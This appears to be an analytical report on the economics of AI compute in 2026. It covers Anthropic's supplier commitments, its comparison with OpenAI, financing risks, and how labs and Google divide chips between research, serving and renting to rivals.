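The contract with Nscale, a British neocloud, is worth up to $44.6 billion, but it is uncertain because Nscale has agreed only to use its "best efforts" to raise the financing. This generally means Nscale has to try hard but hasn't necessarily broken the contract if lenders refuse. As of 19 November, Nscale had yet to find the money, according to Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum.

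Anthropic has smaller deals of this kind too, including one with CoreWeave reported at $6.8 billion.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The draft of 26 October left the total blank, so its first readers added it up. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted up to $750 billion by including chip leases, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion. The draft of 2 November gave the total as $895.4 billion.

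The table divides that total by supplier, in billions of dollars. The second-to-last row is calculated by subtraction and is only approximate, because some of the other figures are minimums and others are maximums.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | What could end or shrink it | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google | 2 November |
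| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon | 2 November |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Serious breach, or blocks not delivered | 2 November |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | May 2026 into 2029 | Notice by either company | 26 October |
| Leases for Anthropic Direct | 125.2, excluding interest | Five years | Fixed rent | 26 October |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Six years | Nscale fails to get financing | November |
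| Lambda | 34.9 | Six years | Anthropic may cancel | 10 November |
| Everything else | About 294 | Up to 2045 | Varies | – |
| Total | 895.4 | Up to 2045 | | 2 November |

The "everything else" row includes a contract with AMD, building leases and possibly extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic estimates that this TPU capacity will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves it out of the filing's table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery and price. Suppliers' filings fill in a few gaps. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found about $11.6 billion of orders at Akamai, a network and cloud company that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name.

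The clearest take-or-pay commitments are the minimums at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. The least firm, at $213.8 billion or 24%, are contracts that can already be terminated or that won't start unless a condition is met, such as the supplier getting its financing, building or permits. Lambda and Nscale account for up to $79.5 billion of the $213.8 billion. AMD's contract also has conditions, including on price and financing.

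The SpaceX contracts are probably not in the $213.8 billion. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that sum by September 2027, and SpaceX alone will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered everything. If Anthropic gave notice to SpaceX as early as it could, it would avoid at least another $80 billion. This leaves about $600 billion, including rent on chips and buildings, that Anthropic would find hard to avoid paying.

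The total rose to $900.9 billion in the draft of 10 November. 金融界 reported about $10 billion of new orders at Microsoft and Google over the previous month, which is more than the increase in the total. The $10 billion probably includes some of the increase at Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) had already reported that increase from the draft of 2 November.

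Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments are spread over nearly two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

The bill rises sharply after the first year, though, averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need to bring in about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

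### OpenAI's plans, and how fast spending grows

OpenAI expects to spend more than Anthropic in the same years. In September it forecast that it would spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in the year, according to Michael Parekh. In April it told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts over eleven months.

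OpenAI's $750 billion isn't comparable with Anthropic's $895.4 billion, because OpenAI's figure is a forecast to 2030 that can include compute it hasn't ordered yet, while Anthropic's covers signed agreements running to 2045. The closest Anthropic figure is the $451.6 billion it expects to pay by the end of 2030, which will grow as it signs more agreements.

OpenAI also buys from many suppliers. Announcements and press reports in 2025 put its contracts at about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, and it made separate chip deals with AMD and Broadcom. Some of these may have changed since. Nearly half of the $610 billion in cloud contracts was with Oracle, so OpenAI depended more on a single supplier than Anthropic does. Anthropic's biggest named supplier, Google, accounts for about 14% of Anthropic's total, or perhaps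 30% with the extra TPU capacity.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months of the year. But its compute spending is growing faster, about fourfold a year compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to a finding dated 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

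The Anthropic estimate rises from $433 million for all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. That is about a 92-fold increase in annual spending in a little over three years, or roughly 4.3-fold growth each year.

Some of that growth reflects higher prices rather than more chips. If Anthropic had paid a third of the price for its $5.0 billion of short-term compute, its annual spending rate would have been $26 billion instead of $40 billion, and growth would have been about 3.7 times a year. Anthropic would still have been growing faster than OpenAI, but fast growth is easier from a smaller base.

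The two labs may now have about equal compute, measured in power. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

### Buying too little or too much

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a lab has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic planned for an outcome near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expected revenue to exceed the plan about nine times out of ten.

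A lab deciding how much compute to buy has a similar problem to a shopkeeper who orders newspapers before knowing how many will sell. If a unit of compute costs *c* and earns *r* when customers use it, each unused unit wastes *c*, and each unit the lab is short loses *r* − *c* in profit. Under the standard formula for this problem, average profit is highest when the chance that demand falls below capacity equals (*r* − *c*) / *r*.

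In the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.72 per dollar of compute, a margin of 0.72 / 1.72, or about 42%. By this formula it should have planned for the 42nd percentile of demand, much more than Amodei said it planned for. But the formula gives every wasted dollar the same weight, and a lab that can't pay its bills loses far more than the rent on idle chips. Anthropic can also cover part of a shortfall by renting compute at short notice. Both are reasons to order less than the formula gives.

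Labs also have a reason to order more, because the $1.72 includes research compute, which brings in no immediate revenue. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.28 billion, or almost $7 per dollar spent on serving. A lab that considered only serving would plan for about the 85th percentile of demand. How much to order depends a lot on how easily the lab can move compute from research to customers when demand is high.

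Amodei implied at the summit that OpenAI was being reckless, saying "There are some players who are YOLO-ing" without naming anyone. For a while investors seemed to agree. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen because of its heavy spending.

Tae Kim took the opposite view that month. He reported, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, that OpenAI was presenting its compute as an advantage, and argued that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand. In May, Amodei said that growth had sharply increased Anthropic's need for compute, in a New York Times article that Parekh quoted. According to the headline, Anthropic could grow 80-fold that year, which a plan based on a 10th-percentile forecast would not have covered.

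Kim was right that there would be a cost. If all of Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter cost three times the long-term price, as its rent for Colossus 1 seems to have done, Anthropic paid about $3.3 billion more than it would have at the long-term price. Patience reports a November Futurum survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Plan allowances are partly a matter of pricing, so the survey overstates the effect of scarce chips, but the gap between Claude and the other two is large.

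Even so, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by September, compared with more than $40 billion at OpenAI in July, although the two companies count revenue differently. Having too little compute didn't stop Anthropic from growing, though it might have grown faster with more.

A lab that buys too much compute faces a slower and more dangerous problem. Most of Anthropic's bills are fixed, while about 80% of its revenue comes from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed orders that customers had yet to use, enough to cover about 15% of its compute bill for the year starting in October.

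Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Patience put the proceeds of its share sale at about $81.3 billion. If Anthropic received all of those proceeds, and its revenue and other running costs stayed at their third-quarter levels, its compute bills would use up the money by about 2030. If revenue instead fell by half, the money would last until about early 2029.

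These dates probably make the danger look closer than it is, because they assume that Anthropic cancels none of its contracts and borrows no more money. But they also show how much growth the contracts depend on. A company with $68 billion of revenue a year would normally be financially sound even if its sales stopped growing.

### Whether money is the limit

Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It cites the nearly $50 billion that lenders put up for chips and buildings for Anthropic, much of it in early 2026, before revenue jumped. Anthropic had announced this programme when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch reasons that lenders should therefore lend much more to labs that now earn several times as much. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August,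 up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

The argument depends heavily on guarantees. Of the $34.5 billion for TPUs, lenders took only $4.5 billion, or 13%, without Broadcom's protection, and they asked for 8.5% interest on it. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At up to $34.5 billion a gigawatt, that could mean almost $700 billion of debt, of which Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion if it kept to the same share. Lenders are unlikely to value that guarantee as highly as one for $30 billion. Epoch expects lenders to need less protection after a few years of payments. That may happen, but there is little time before 2028.

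Neocloud executives take a different view from Epoch. The Information described capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck in its account of a panel with executives of CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, which all depend on borrowed money. On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk competes with the neoclouds to rent out data centres, so he may want customers to worry about them.

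Bond prices are better evidence than either. Patience reported in November that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15%, against 5.75% on most of Anthropic's TPU debt, which is secured by the racks and backed by Broadcom. Nvidia, which has helped neoclouds with financing, said the same week that its support would be "disciplined and selective" and start only once a neocloud had its own money and working capacity.

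Epoch's claim therefore seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for the next year or so. Anthropic has just raised $81.3 billion from shareholders, and it still has access to suppliers' guarantees. The claim fits the neoclouds less well, since they borrowed under easier conditions and now have to pay far more, if they can borrow at all. Their financing problems delay the capacity that labs have ordered. If Lambda and Nscale can't build, Anthropic will have to place up to $79.5 billion of orders elsewhere, and the suppliers most able to take them are Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

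## How does a company choose between training, serving and renting out?

If Google, Amazon or Microsoft rents more chips to Anthropic, it has fewer for its own models. Economists' standard method for comparing uses of a scarce resource shows what a company would need to know before renting chips to a rival.

### The last chip-hour

Suppose a company has C GPUs for the coming year and can't get more in time. It uses R of them for research and S for serving its own customers, and rents out L, so R + S + L = C.

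The company starts with its best experiments and its best-paying customers, so each extra GPU adds less value than the one before. If the last GPU-hour that goes to research is worth $15 and the last one that goes to serving is worth $10, the company gains $5 an hour by moving a GPU from serving to research. It should keep moving GPUs until the two values are equal.

If the renter doesn't compete with the owner, a rented GPU-hour is worth the rent, w. If the renter is a rival, the owner also has to count the harm. Let h be the owner's loss from whatever the rival does with one extra GPU-hour, such as winning customers, forcing prices down or building a better model. Refusing the rival doesn't always prevent this loss, because the rival may find the capacity somewhere else. Let d be the chance that it would, from 0 (no other supplier) to 1 (certain to find one). Renting then costs the owner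 h(1 − d) on average, and at the best split:

V_R = V_S = w − h(1 − d)

The right-hand side is the net value of renting. If that value is below both V_R and V_S even when the company keeps every GPU for itself, the company should rent out nothing.

The relevant cost of using a chip is the opportunity cost, the value of the best use that the company gives up. The price the company paid for its chips doesn't appear in the formula, because that money is gone whatever the company does next. Electricity makes little difference unless the alternative to renting is leaving the chip idle, since a busy chip draws roughly the same power whoever is using it.

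### A worked example

Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). That is about $8,360 per GPU per month, or about $11.50 an hour. The fee also covers CPUs, memory and other components, so the price of the GPU alone is lower. An owner deciding how to use its machines should still count the whole fee, since its own researchers would need the CPUs and memory too.

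A hypothetical owner has 100,000 GPUs, divided into blocks of 10,000. The table shows the value per GPU-hour of each additional block used for research or serving. These values are invented, unlike the rent.

| Block | Research | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| First | $30 | $25 |
| Second | $22 | $19 |
| Third | $16 | $14 |
| Fourth | $12 | $10 |
| Fifth | $9 | $7 |
| Sixth | $7 | $5 |

If the owner keeps all ten blocks, it gives five to research and four to serving, and the tenth is worth $7 in either. If a customer that isn't a rival offers $11.50 an hour, the owner should rent out the three blocks it values at $10, $9 and $7. It gains $1.50, $2.50 and $4.50 an hour on them, or about $745 million in total over a year.

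If the customer is a rival, the number of GPUs the owner should rent out depends on h and d. Each cell below shows that number and the net value of renting.

| Harm per GPU-hour | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = $2 | $9.50; 20,000 | $10.50; 30,000 | $11.30; 30,000 |
| h = $10 | $1.50; none | $6.50; none | $10.50; 30,000 |
| h = $20 | −$8.50; none | $1.50; none | $9.50; 20,000 |

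The owner should rent out at least one block whenever h(1 − d) is below $4.50, which is the rent minus the $7 that the tenth block earns in house. That requires d to be above 0.55 when h is $10, and above about 0.78 when h is $20.

An owner can lose a lot by misjudging these numbers. If it rents out three blocks assuming the harm is zero, when h is $10 and d is 0.5, the blocks are worth $6.50 an hour instead of $11.50, and the expected gain of $745 million becomes a loss of about $570 million. Its accounts would show the same rental income in both cases.

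### How large the harm might be

Nobody publishes h, but Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of it for chips that a rival uses to serve customers. Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving in the first half of 2026. If a GPU-hour cost it about $3, it earned about $20 per GPU-hour.

The harm to the chips' owner depends on how much of that $20 would otherwise have gone to the owner, a share economists call the diversion ratio. If the ratio is 5% and the owner would have kept 85 cents of each dollar as profit, h is about $0.85, which is small next to a rent of $11.50. If the two companies sell similar products to the same customers and the ratio is 50%, h is $8.50. With d at 0, the net value of renting is only $3, and the owner in the example should keep its chips. So a company whose own models have few customers would lose much less by supplying Anthropic than one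 that competes with Claude for every contract.

During a shortage, an owner that is already turning customers away loses little when a rival takes one of them, because it can give the freed capacity to the next customer in line. The part of h that comes from lost sales is therefore close to zero for as long as the queue lasts. The shortage also makes it harder for the rival to find chips elsewhere, which lowers d, but a low d matters little if h is small.

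Research is different because a queue of customers today doesn't protect a company from a rival's better model next year. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to "close the loop", meaning that its AI speeds up its own research. If that is right, renting a rival a GPU-hour for research could hurt the owner far more than losing a few sales. How much more depends on whether extra compute really produces better models.

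An owner can't avoid helping a rival's research by renting it chips for serving only. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said the company would use the SpaceX capacity for consumers and heavy individual users, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of a podcast interview. But Anthropic can move work between its different kinds of chip, so serving customers at SpaceX frees chips elsewhere for research. The harm to the owner depends on how the rival uses all its compute, even if the contract restricts the rented chips.

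The value of d depends on the length and size of the order. A lab can replace a few hundred GPUs within days. Anthropic needed more than a month in the spring of 2026 to find a site the size of Colossus 1, and if SpaceX had refused, Anthropic would probably have ended up with a smaller site or a later one. Over three years, almost any lab with money can find another supplier, so refusing a long contract protects the owner less than refusing a short one, at least in a shortage.

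Owning shares in the rival also reduces the harm. Google and Amazon are both investors in Anthropic. If a compute owner holds 10% of a rival that earns $8 of profit on an extra GPU-hour, the owner's stake gains about $0.80. This would cancel nearly all the harm in the 5% example above, but less than a tenth of it in the 50% example.

### When supplying a rival is profitable

A rival will pay at most what a GPU-hour is worth to it, and the owner should accept no less than V_R (or V_S) plus h(1 − d). A deal is possible if the rival's maximum is higher than the owner's minimum. With the numbers above, a rival that earns $20 from a GPU-hour and an owner whose last GPU-hour is worth $7 can agree on a rent as long as h(1 − d) is below $13. So a company can gain by renting to a strong competitor, and a stronger competitor can afford more rent.

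This is a version of an old argument about vertical integration, in which a company makes an input and also uses it to compete with its customers. A rival that uses the input better will pay more for it than the owner could earn by using it. The owner can then take part of the rival's profit through the price, without having to beat the rival. The argument works best when the rival reaches customers the owner can't.

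Renting compute to a rival works less well when the two companies would mostly compete for the same customers. Suppose the owner alone would make $100 million from an AI coding tool, but competition would lower prices and leave the two companies with $70 million combined. Even if the owner took all the rival's earnings as rent, it would end up with only $70 million, so it would do better to refuse. The lower prices benefit customers, so the owner can't recover the other $30 million through rent.

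*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, 2007) explains why a monopoly supplier can be more likely to refuse to sell to its customers if it also competes with them. Foreclosure means denying rivals proper access to an input they need. A supplier that doesn't compete with its customers has trouble keeping supply tight. After selling to one customer, it is tempted to sell to the next, and each customer, expecting this, offers less at the start. A supplier that owns one of the competing companies has a reason to restrict sales, because each sale to a rival hurts its own business.

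The conclusion changes if there is a second supplier, even a more expensive one. The rival can then buy there, so a refusal to sell loses the sale without removing the competition. The integrated company does better by selling to the rival at just below the other supplier's price. In the formula, d is then close to 1 and the harm term nearly disappears. This case is probably closer to the compute market than monopoly is, since Anthropic alone buys from at least eight suppliers.

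A company may also refuse a sale, or buy up capacity it doesn't need, to make supplies more expensive for its rivals. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) showed that this can be profitable even if it raises the company's own costs. In their model, it is profitable when the market price rises by more than the company's average cost. The strategy can work without driving rivals out of business. Unlike a price war, it doesn't require a long period of losses first, because higher costs make rivals charge more or sell less immediately.

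In the worked example, keeping the three blocks off the market costs the owner about $745 million a year in lost profit. If it sells $7 billion of AI services a year, it would have to raise its prices by nearly 11% to recover this. But 30,000 GPUs are too few to raise prices that much. At Colossus 1, about 220,000 GPUs draw 300 megawatts, so 30,000 similar GPUs would draw about 41 megawatts, less than 1% of the capacity forecasters expect Anthropic alone to have at the end of 2026. Any rise in rents would also benefit every other supplier, while the owner would bear the whole cost. Withholding chips could work only for a supplier with a large share of the market or for several suppliers acting together, and competition law generally forbids such coordination.

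### What the formula leaves out

Serving and renting out bring in money now, which can pay for the next order of chips, while research brings in nothing until it produces a better model. For a company that borrows at 15%, as some neoclouds do, $11.50 of rent per GPU-hour today is worth about $15.20 in two years. If a research project pays off in two years and has a one-in-three chance of working, a success must be worth about $46 per GPU-hour to match the rent. At 5.75%, the rate on most of Anthropic's TPU debt, it must be worth about $39. In this example, the odds of success matter far more than the interest rate.

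Income from serving or renting out chips also helps when a company needs outside finance. Epoch AI points out that lenders normally want a higher return from a company with a short record, however fast it has grown. Research doesn't add to that record, even when it is the better use of a chip, but each quarter of steady income does, and may make the next data centre cheaper to finance.

A company that rents out its chips on a long contract gives up the option to take them back. Suppose a GPU-hour is worth $8 to its owner this year and, depending on whether a new model succeeds, is equally likely to be worth $8 or $20 next year. A fixed two-year contract at $11.50 an hour brings in $23 for one hour in each year. If the owner can end the contract after a year, it will use the chip itself if the hour is worth $20 and keep renting it out if not. On average, it gets $11.50 in the first year and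 $15.75 in the second, or $27.25 in total. To match this, the fixed contract would need a rent of about $13.60 an hour.

Either side can end Google's contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after December 2026. This lets SpaceX take its chips back, but it also lets Google leave, which Google is most likely to do when rents have fallen and SpaceX would most like to keep the contract. An owner doesn't necessarily gain from a right to cancel if the customer gets the same right in exchange.

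The formula also assumes that companies can move chips one at a time, but large training runs don't work that way. A lab that plans a run on 100,000 linked GPUs and rents out 30,000 of them may have to redesign the run or delay it until after a competitor has released something similar. The lab then has to compare whole plans, because the value of the last GPU-hour is little help.

Research can also reduce the need for serving compute. According to Podcast Digest, Rao said a new generation of models is now commonly three times cheaper to serve. A saving of that size on the work Anthropic did for customers in the first half of 2026 would have freed about $1.6 billion. Cheaper serving usually brings more use, so Anthropic would probably spend much of the saving on more requests.

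Nobody can measure V_R directly, because the value of an experiment is unclear until long after it ends. Companies therefore decide the split partly by argument and partly by rules of thumb. The labs that rent most of their compute have shared the most about how they decide.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

A model-only lab doesn't rent out chips, but it still has to compare research with serving. It can usually rent more chips from others, so V_R and V_S should both equal the price of the next GPU-hour it could rent.

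Anthropic's managers meet every day to divide compute between model development, the company's own use of Claude, and customers, according to the notes for *Krishna Rao* (2026), an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best. Rao said Anthropic won't let compute for model development fall below a certain amount, "even if it means it's harder to serve customers". He also said that if employees stopped using Claude, Anthropic could use the freed capacity to earn billions of dollars more in revenue. Anthropic keeps using Claude internally because it expects this to speed up research.

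Model development gets a guaranteed minimum of compute, even though under the formula a lab would compare the value of each use hour by hour. This minimum may be sensible, because customers complain at once, while the harm from delaying an experiment shows up much later. If managers decided the split afresh each day, they might find a good reason to take chips from research nearly every day.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of it went to research and less than a third to serving customers. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers implies a share of 27%.

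This means Anthropic had some choice about the usage limits it set in March. If it had moved a tenth of its other compute to customers, serving capacity would have grown by about 27%. The available increase was probably smaller, because some training sites are a poor fit for serving. Podcast Digest infers that Anthropic deliberately set the limits to protect research, which fits Rao's remark about the floor and the size of the research budget.

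If Anthropic wanted to give up as little revenue as possible, it was also right to limit subscribers. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, reports that subscriptions brought in only $6.9 billion, or 21% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Because subscribers pay a flat fee, V_S for an extra hour of their use is almost zero until the limits annoy them enough that they leave. But they could leave easily, and when Anthropic capped use in its busiest hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios.

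The average revenue of $7 per dollar of serving compute is therefore a poor guide to what one more dollar would have earned. The price Anthropic paid for extra chips is a better one. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 at about $7.80 per GPU-hour, which shows that it valued the capacity at least that much. It could have taken chips from research instead and paid nothing extra, so it must have valued the research it would have lost at roughly $7.80 per GPU-hour or more. Anthropic may have overestimated the value of that research.

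According to Podcast Digest, Rao also said that Anthropic buys enough compute for the top of its range of forecasts and moves chips between uses when demand turns out lower. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement five months earlier that Anthropic planned near the 10th percentile. The company may have changed its approach after demand exceeded its plans, or the summary may have simplified what Rao said. In either case, a lab can do useful research on chips that customers don't need.

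Axios quotes Amodei as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. But integrated companies do have a partial hedge, because they can rent out compute they don't use, as SpaceX did. This hedge is weakest when the whole industry has overbought, because everyone then wants to rent out chips at once.

### How the split compares across labs

The table shows estimates for four labs in billions of dollars. The research share is the part of the total that didn't go to serving.

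| Lab and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 5 | About 2 | About 71% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 6.5 | 2.4 | Up to 73% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 95% |

The figures for Anthropic in 2025 and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs, come from Epoch AI. The Chinese labs' figures are the most reliable, since both published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. They had few customers at the time, which is probably why research used nearly all their compute. A lab needs about the same compute to train a model for a thousand customers as for a million.

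Epoch estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending from press reports. The Information had reported $4.1 billion of training costs and a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch took the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, to be the cost of serving, for a total of $6.8 billion. Anthropic's later filing allows a check on that total. Sacra gives compute spending of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter was about $2.0 billion, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts revenue at 67 to 69 cents per dollar of compute in that quarter. That makes the full-year compute bill roughly $7.4 billion, so Epoch's estimate was about 8% too low. This check doesn't show whether Epoch's split between research and serving was right.

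Taken at face value, two estimates show the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to research rising from 60% to as much as 73% while revenue was growing very fast. Revenue per dollar of serving compute rose from about $1.70 to almost $7. Either models becoming cheaper to run or customers moving to higher-priced models could explain much of that increase. But the estimates come from different sources and may count different things as serving, so the rise in the research share is doubtful. In both, Anthropic spends more on research than on serving customers.

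Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research money on experiments, and only a minority on the final training runs of models it released. So even in 2024, the compute that produced a finished model was a fairly small part of what a lab needed.

OpenAI's bill has since grown several times over. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft. This fits Greg Brockman's testimony, which implies that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025. The payments to Microsoft cover both research and serving, so they don't show how OpenAI divided its compute between the two.

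OpenAI earned about 78 cents in revenue per dollar spent on compute in 2025, if Brockman's figure is right, and Anthropic about 62 cents. Anthropic earned $1.77 per dollar of compute in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI would earn around 80 cents, based on its annualised revenue of a little over $40 billion in July and the $50 billion compute bill that Brockman expects for the year.

OpenAI's lower revenue per dollar of compute doesn't mean that it does more research than Anthropic. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, according to Sacra, and most of them probably pay nothing. Serving them takes a lot of chips and brings in little money, so OpenAI could easily spend a larger share of its compute on serving than Anthropic does and still earn less per dollar.

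### Why accounts blur the line

Accounting categories don't match the uses in the formula. Anthropic's research and development expense was $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, which is more than its entire compute bill. At least $3.2 billion of that expense must be for things other than compute, probably mostly staff salaries and shares. Treating a lab's R&D expense as its research compute therefore overstates how much it spends on that compute.

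Employees' use of Claude could count as either serving or research. When a researcher asks Claude to write code, the chips are serving a finished model, but the purpose is research. Rao said Claude Code writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, so the amounts are large. Anthropic probably counts this use as research, since its serving estimate covers customers, so part of the "research" share in the table is probably compute used to answer employees' requests.

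Free users also make it hard to measure how profitable serving is. Their questions use the same chips as paying customers' questions, but a company can count the cost as marketing, which makes serving look more profitable. A lab also has to keep chips ready for busy mornings and may run experiments on them at night. It could reasonably charge serving for the whole cost of those chips, or only for the cost of the daytime hours.

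Prices blur the line further, because the same hour of work can cost very different amounts on different chips. Short-term chips made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter. If they cost three times as much as the others, as Colossus 1 seems to, they provided only about a quarter of the chip-hours. Suppose serving also took a quarter of the hours. For the same work, Anthropic would have a serving bill of $5.0 billion and a margin of about 70% if it charged the short-term chips to serving, or a bill of $1.7 billion and a margin of about 90% if it charged them to research.

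A published margin depends on which compute costs it includes. The 85% in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* matches the share of first-half revenue left after subtracting the $2.4 billion of serving compute. Subtracting all compute leaves 45%. The 85% is relevant to whether each customer is profitable, and the 45% to whether Anthropic can also pay for its next model.

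Anthropic reports a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all compute spending. Sacra warns that this isn't a gross margin, because it includes compute that isn't used to serve customers. The ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to about 1.40 and then 2.08, before high costs in the third quarter of 2026 pulled it down. A lab can raise the ratio by serving customers more cheaply or by cutting research. Cutting research would look good for a year or so, but the lab might then lose its best customers.

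Leasing can also make a lab's compute efficiency look higher. If a lab leases chips under a contract that accountants treat as borrowing, part of what it pays is recorded as interest instead of compute. More of Anthropic's chips may come through such leases as Anthropic Direct grows, and the 9% interest on its Broadcom notes is also a financing cost. If Anthropic's compute efficiency is higher in 2027, part of the increase could come from how its costs are classified.

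## How does Google split chips between Gemini and its cloud?

Google has more uses for a chip than a lab that only rents chips from others. It can use the same chip to train Gemini, answer questions in Search and the Gemini app, or rent it to outside customers, including Anthropic. In October 2026, Sundar Pichai explained on the Big Technology Podcast who gets chips first when there aren't enough.

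### The rule

When Google divides its compute, research and model development at its AI lab, Google DeepMind, come first. Each of the other businesses then plans from its own long-range forecast. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes Pichai as saying that Google makes sure it has enough compute "to invest in the frontier" and that this is "non-negotiable". Pichai traced this rule to 2015, when he decided that Google would put AI first.

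He had said much the same in July, when he told investors that compute for the frontier was "our first priority" (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). In October, 龙 reports, he added that Google Cloud is giving up short-term revenue at any given moment to support frontier development.

This admission reveals less than it seems to, because any company that does research on chips it could rent out gives up some rental income. Pichai didn't say how many chips "enough" means or what share of Google's compute goes to research. At the $11.50 per GPU-hour that Google pays SpaceX, 100,000 GPUs would bring in about $10 billion a year, or about 8% of Google Cloud's current annual revenue. Google could be giving up several times that amount or much less.

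Google's rule protects research from daily customer demand, as Anthropic's guaranteed minimum for model development does, but Google's customers include companies that would pay a great deal for the same chips. Outsiders can't check whether the last chip Google assigns to research is worth more to it than the rent that chip could earn.

### Why the frontier comes first

Pichai argued that a company at the frontier sees new abilities before others do and has more time to prepare for them. Google's own record on compute is poor evidence for this. It was building frontier models in 2024, when it decided how much capacity to have in 2026, but didn't foresee how much compute agents would use.

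He also argued that better models help build the next ones. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had told DeepMind researchers that Gemini 4 Argon, the company's newest flagship model, was developed with more help from AI models than earlier versions were. Pichai said AI systems now work alongside researchers at every stage of development, though he thought Google was still a long way from models that improve themselves without people. If he is right, this is the best reason for the rule, because a lab that fell a generation behind would build its next model with worse tools, and income from renting out chips would not easily make up for that.

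The only numbers he offered are about Google's own engineers. In the four weeks after Argon's release, they submitted 30% more code changes, and the share they had to undo fell by about a third, according to 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发* (2026). Together these figures imply that the total number of undone changes fell by about 13%, so the engineers don't seem to have become more careless as they sped up.

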